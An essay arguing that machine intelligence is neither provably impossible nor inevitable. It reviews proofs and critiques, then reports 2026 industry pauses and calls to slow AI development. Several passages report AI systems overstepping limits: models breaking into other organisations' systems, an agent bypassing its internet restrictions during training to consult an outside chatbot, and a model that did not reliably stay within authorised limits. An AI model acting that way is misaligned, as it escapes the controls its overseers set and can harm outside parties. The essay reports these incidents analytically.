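The claim that machine intelligence is impossible needs as much justification as the claim that it is inevitable. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no practical method could create human-like AI by learning from data.

They imagine a learning method that receives examples of situations and what people did in them. It must use these to find a program, no longer than a set length, that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random guessing would. They compare this task with a puzzle in which every example is labelled 0 or 1. The solver is guaranteed that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. Computer scientists regard this puzzle as intractable,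 meaning that no method could solve large versions of it in a reasonable time.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a practical method for learning human behaviour could also solve the puzzle, because someone could use it on the labelled examples and check whether the program it found beat a coin toss. Since no practical method can solve the puzzle, they conclude that none can learn human behaviour.

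Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The puzzle's examples can come from almost any source, including a cipher designed to look random. Human behaviour is much more structured. Chess players, for instance, choose only legal moves. A method could learn from that structure and still fail on ciphers, so it wouldn't have to solve the puzzle.

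Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work equally well with photographs in place of human behaviour. It would then show that no practical method could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet. AlexNet learned to do this in 2012, so the proof, or van Rooij and colleagues' interpretation of it, must be wrong.

This objection defeats the proof in its present form, but it doesn't establish that a computer can learn human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy acknowledges this and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. To repair their proof, they would need to define human behaviour precisely and allow for a network whose design happens to suit it. Neerlandistiek (2024), a website about Dutch language and literature, gives a more cautious version of the theorem in its report of a talk by van Rooij. In this version,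 learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a type of network.

Even a valid proof would cover only machines that imitate people. A machine could do most intellectual work in a different way, as a calculator does arithmetic. In an abstract for a MathPsych conference, van Rooij calls the AI systems people might soon create "at best decoys". She worries mainly that they will mislead scientists about the human mind. But a decoy that did most people's work as well as they do would still count as machine intelligence.

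In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe argue instead from the complexity of the world. They say that a machine would have to cope with open-ended situations in which past averages are no guide to the future, and that nobody will be able to build the models this requires. But people cope with such situations without an accurate mathematical model of them, so it isn't obvious that a machine would need one.

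Landgrebe and Smith also distrust rising test scores, because models may have seen the answers in training and many tests are badly made. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found both problems when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks. But the badly made tests rejected correct solutions, so they understated the models' ability.

### Companies pause, and rivals release

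In February 2026 Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change reflects a belief that others would continue development if Anthropic stopped.

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some work that summer after their models broke into other organisations' systems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it put a two-week pause on the training that prepared its latest models for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

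Other companies kept releasing models. SpaceX's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), and DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026). The companies had probably been preparing these models for months, so the releases don't show that anyone took advantage of the pauses. OpenAI itself began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

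The summer pauses caused little delay. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer that makes no progress for two weeks ends up about 8 percent behind where it would have been, and OpenAI had stopped only part of its work.

OpenAI took a larger step in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an AI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards.

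OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later, though it restricted access at first.

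These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and still withheld a product it could have sold. But both companies wanted to keep building machine intelligence, only more safely, and investors and staff can accept a temporary pause for that purpose much more easily than a permanent halt.

The pauses also weren't independent. OpenAI and Anthropic train similar kinds of agents and test them in similar ways, and they disclosed similar accidents within weeks of each other. Meta also delayed a launch, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A more serious accident might therefore lead several companies to stop at once. That would be a dangerous way to coordinate, because people outside the companies would suffer much of the damage first.

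### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

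Evaluators may find dangerous behaviour, but they don't limit how fast anyone trains the next model. An agreement on pace would, but American competition law makes one difficult because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. The companies would probably need the government's permission, and a company that stayed out of the agreement could overtake the rest. Amodei's proposal is therefore an attempt at joint action by people who doubt that their own company could achieve much by stopping alone.

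President Trump did not want to help them slow down. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies joined voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

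A few days earlier, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It might also help them develop the trust and inspection methods that a later limit would require, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

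Trump's refusal makes a slowdown less likely while he is in office, but it isn't evidence that a slowdown is impossible, because he is one of the people who could order it. A government that wanted to slow AI could start with data centres and chip suppliers. Anyone who claims that AI is strictly inevitable has to explain why no realistic government would do this, or why the attempt would fail.

Investors didn't treat the pauses as the start of a general halt. During the summer pauses, the four biggest companies' capital spending was still far above the previous year's, and in November investors bought Anthropic's new shares.
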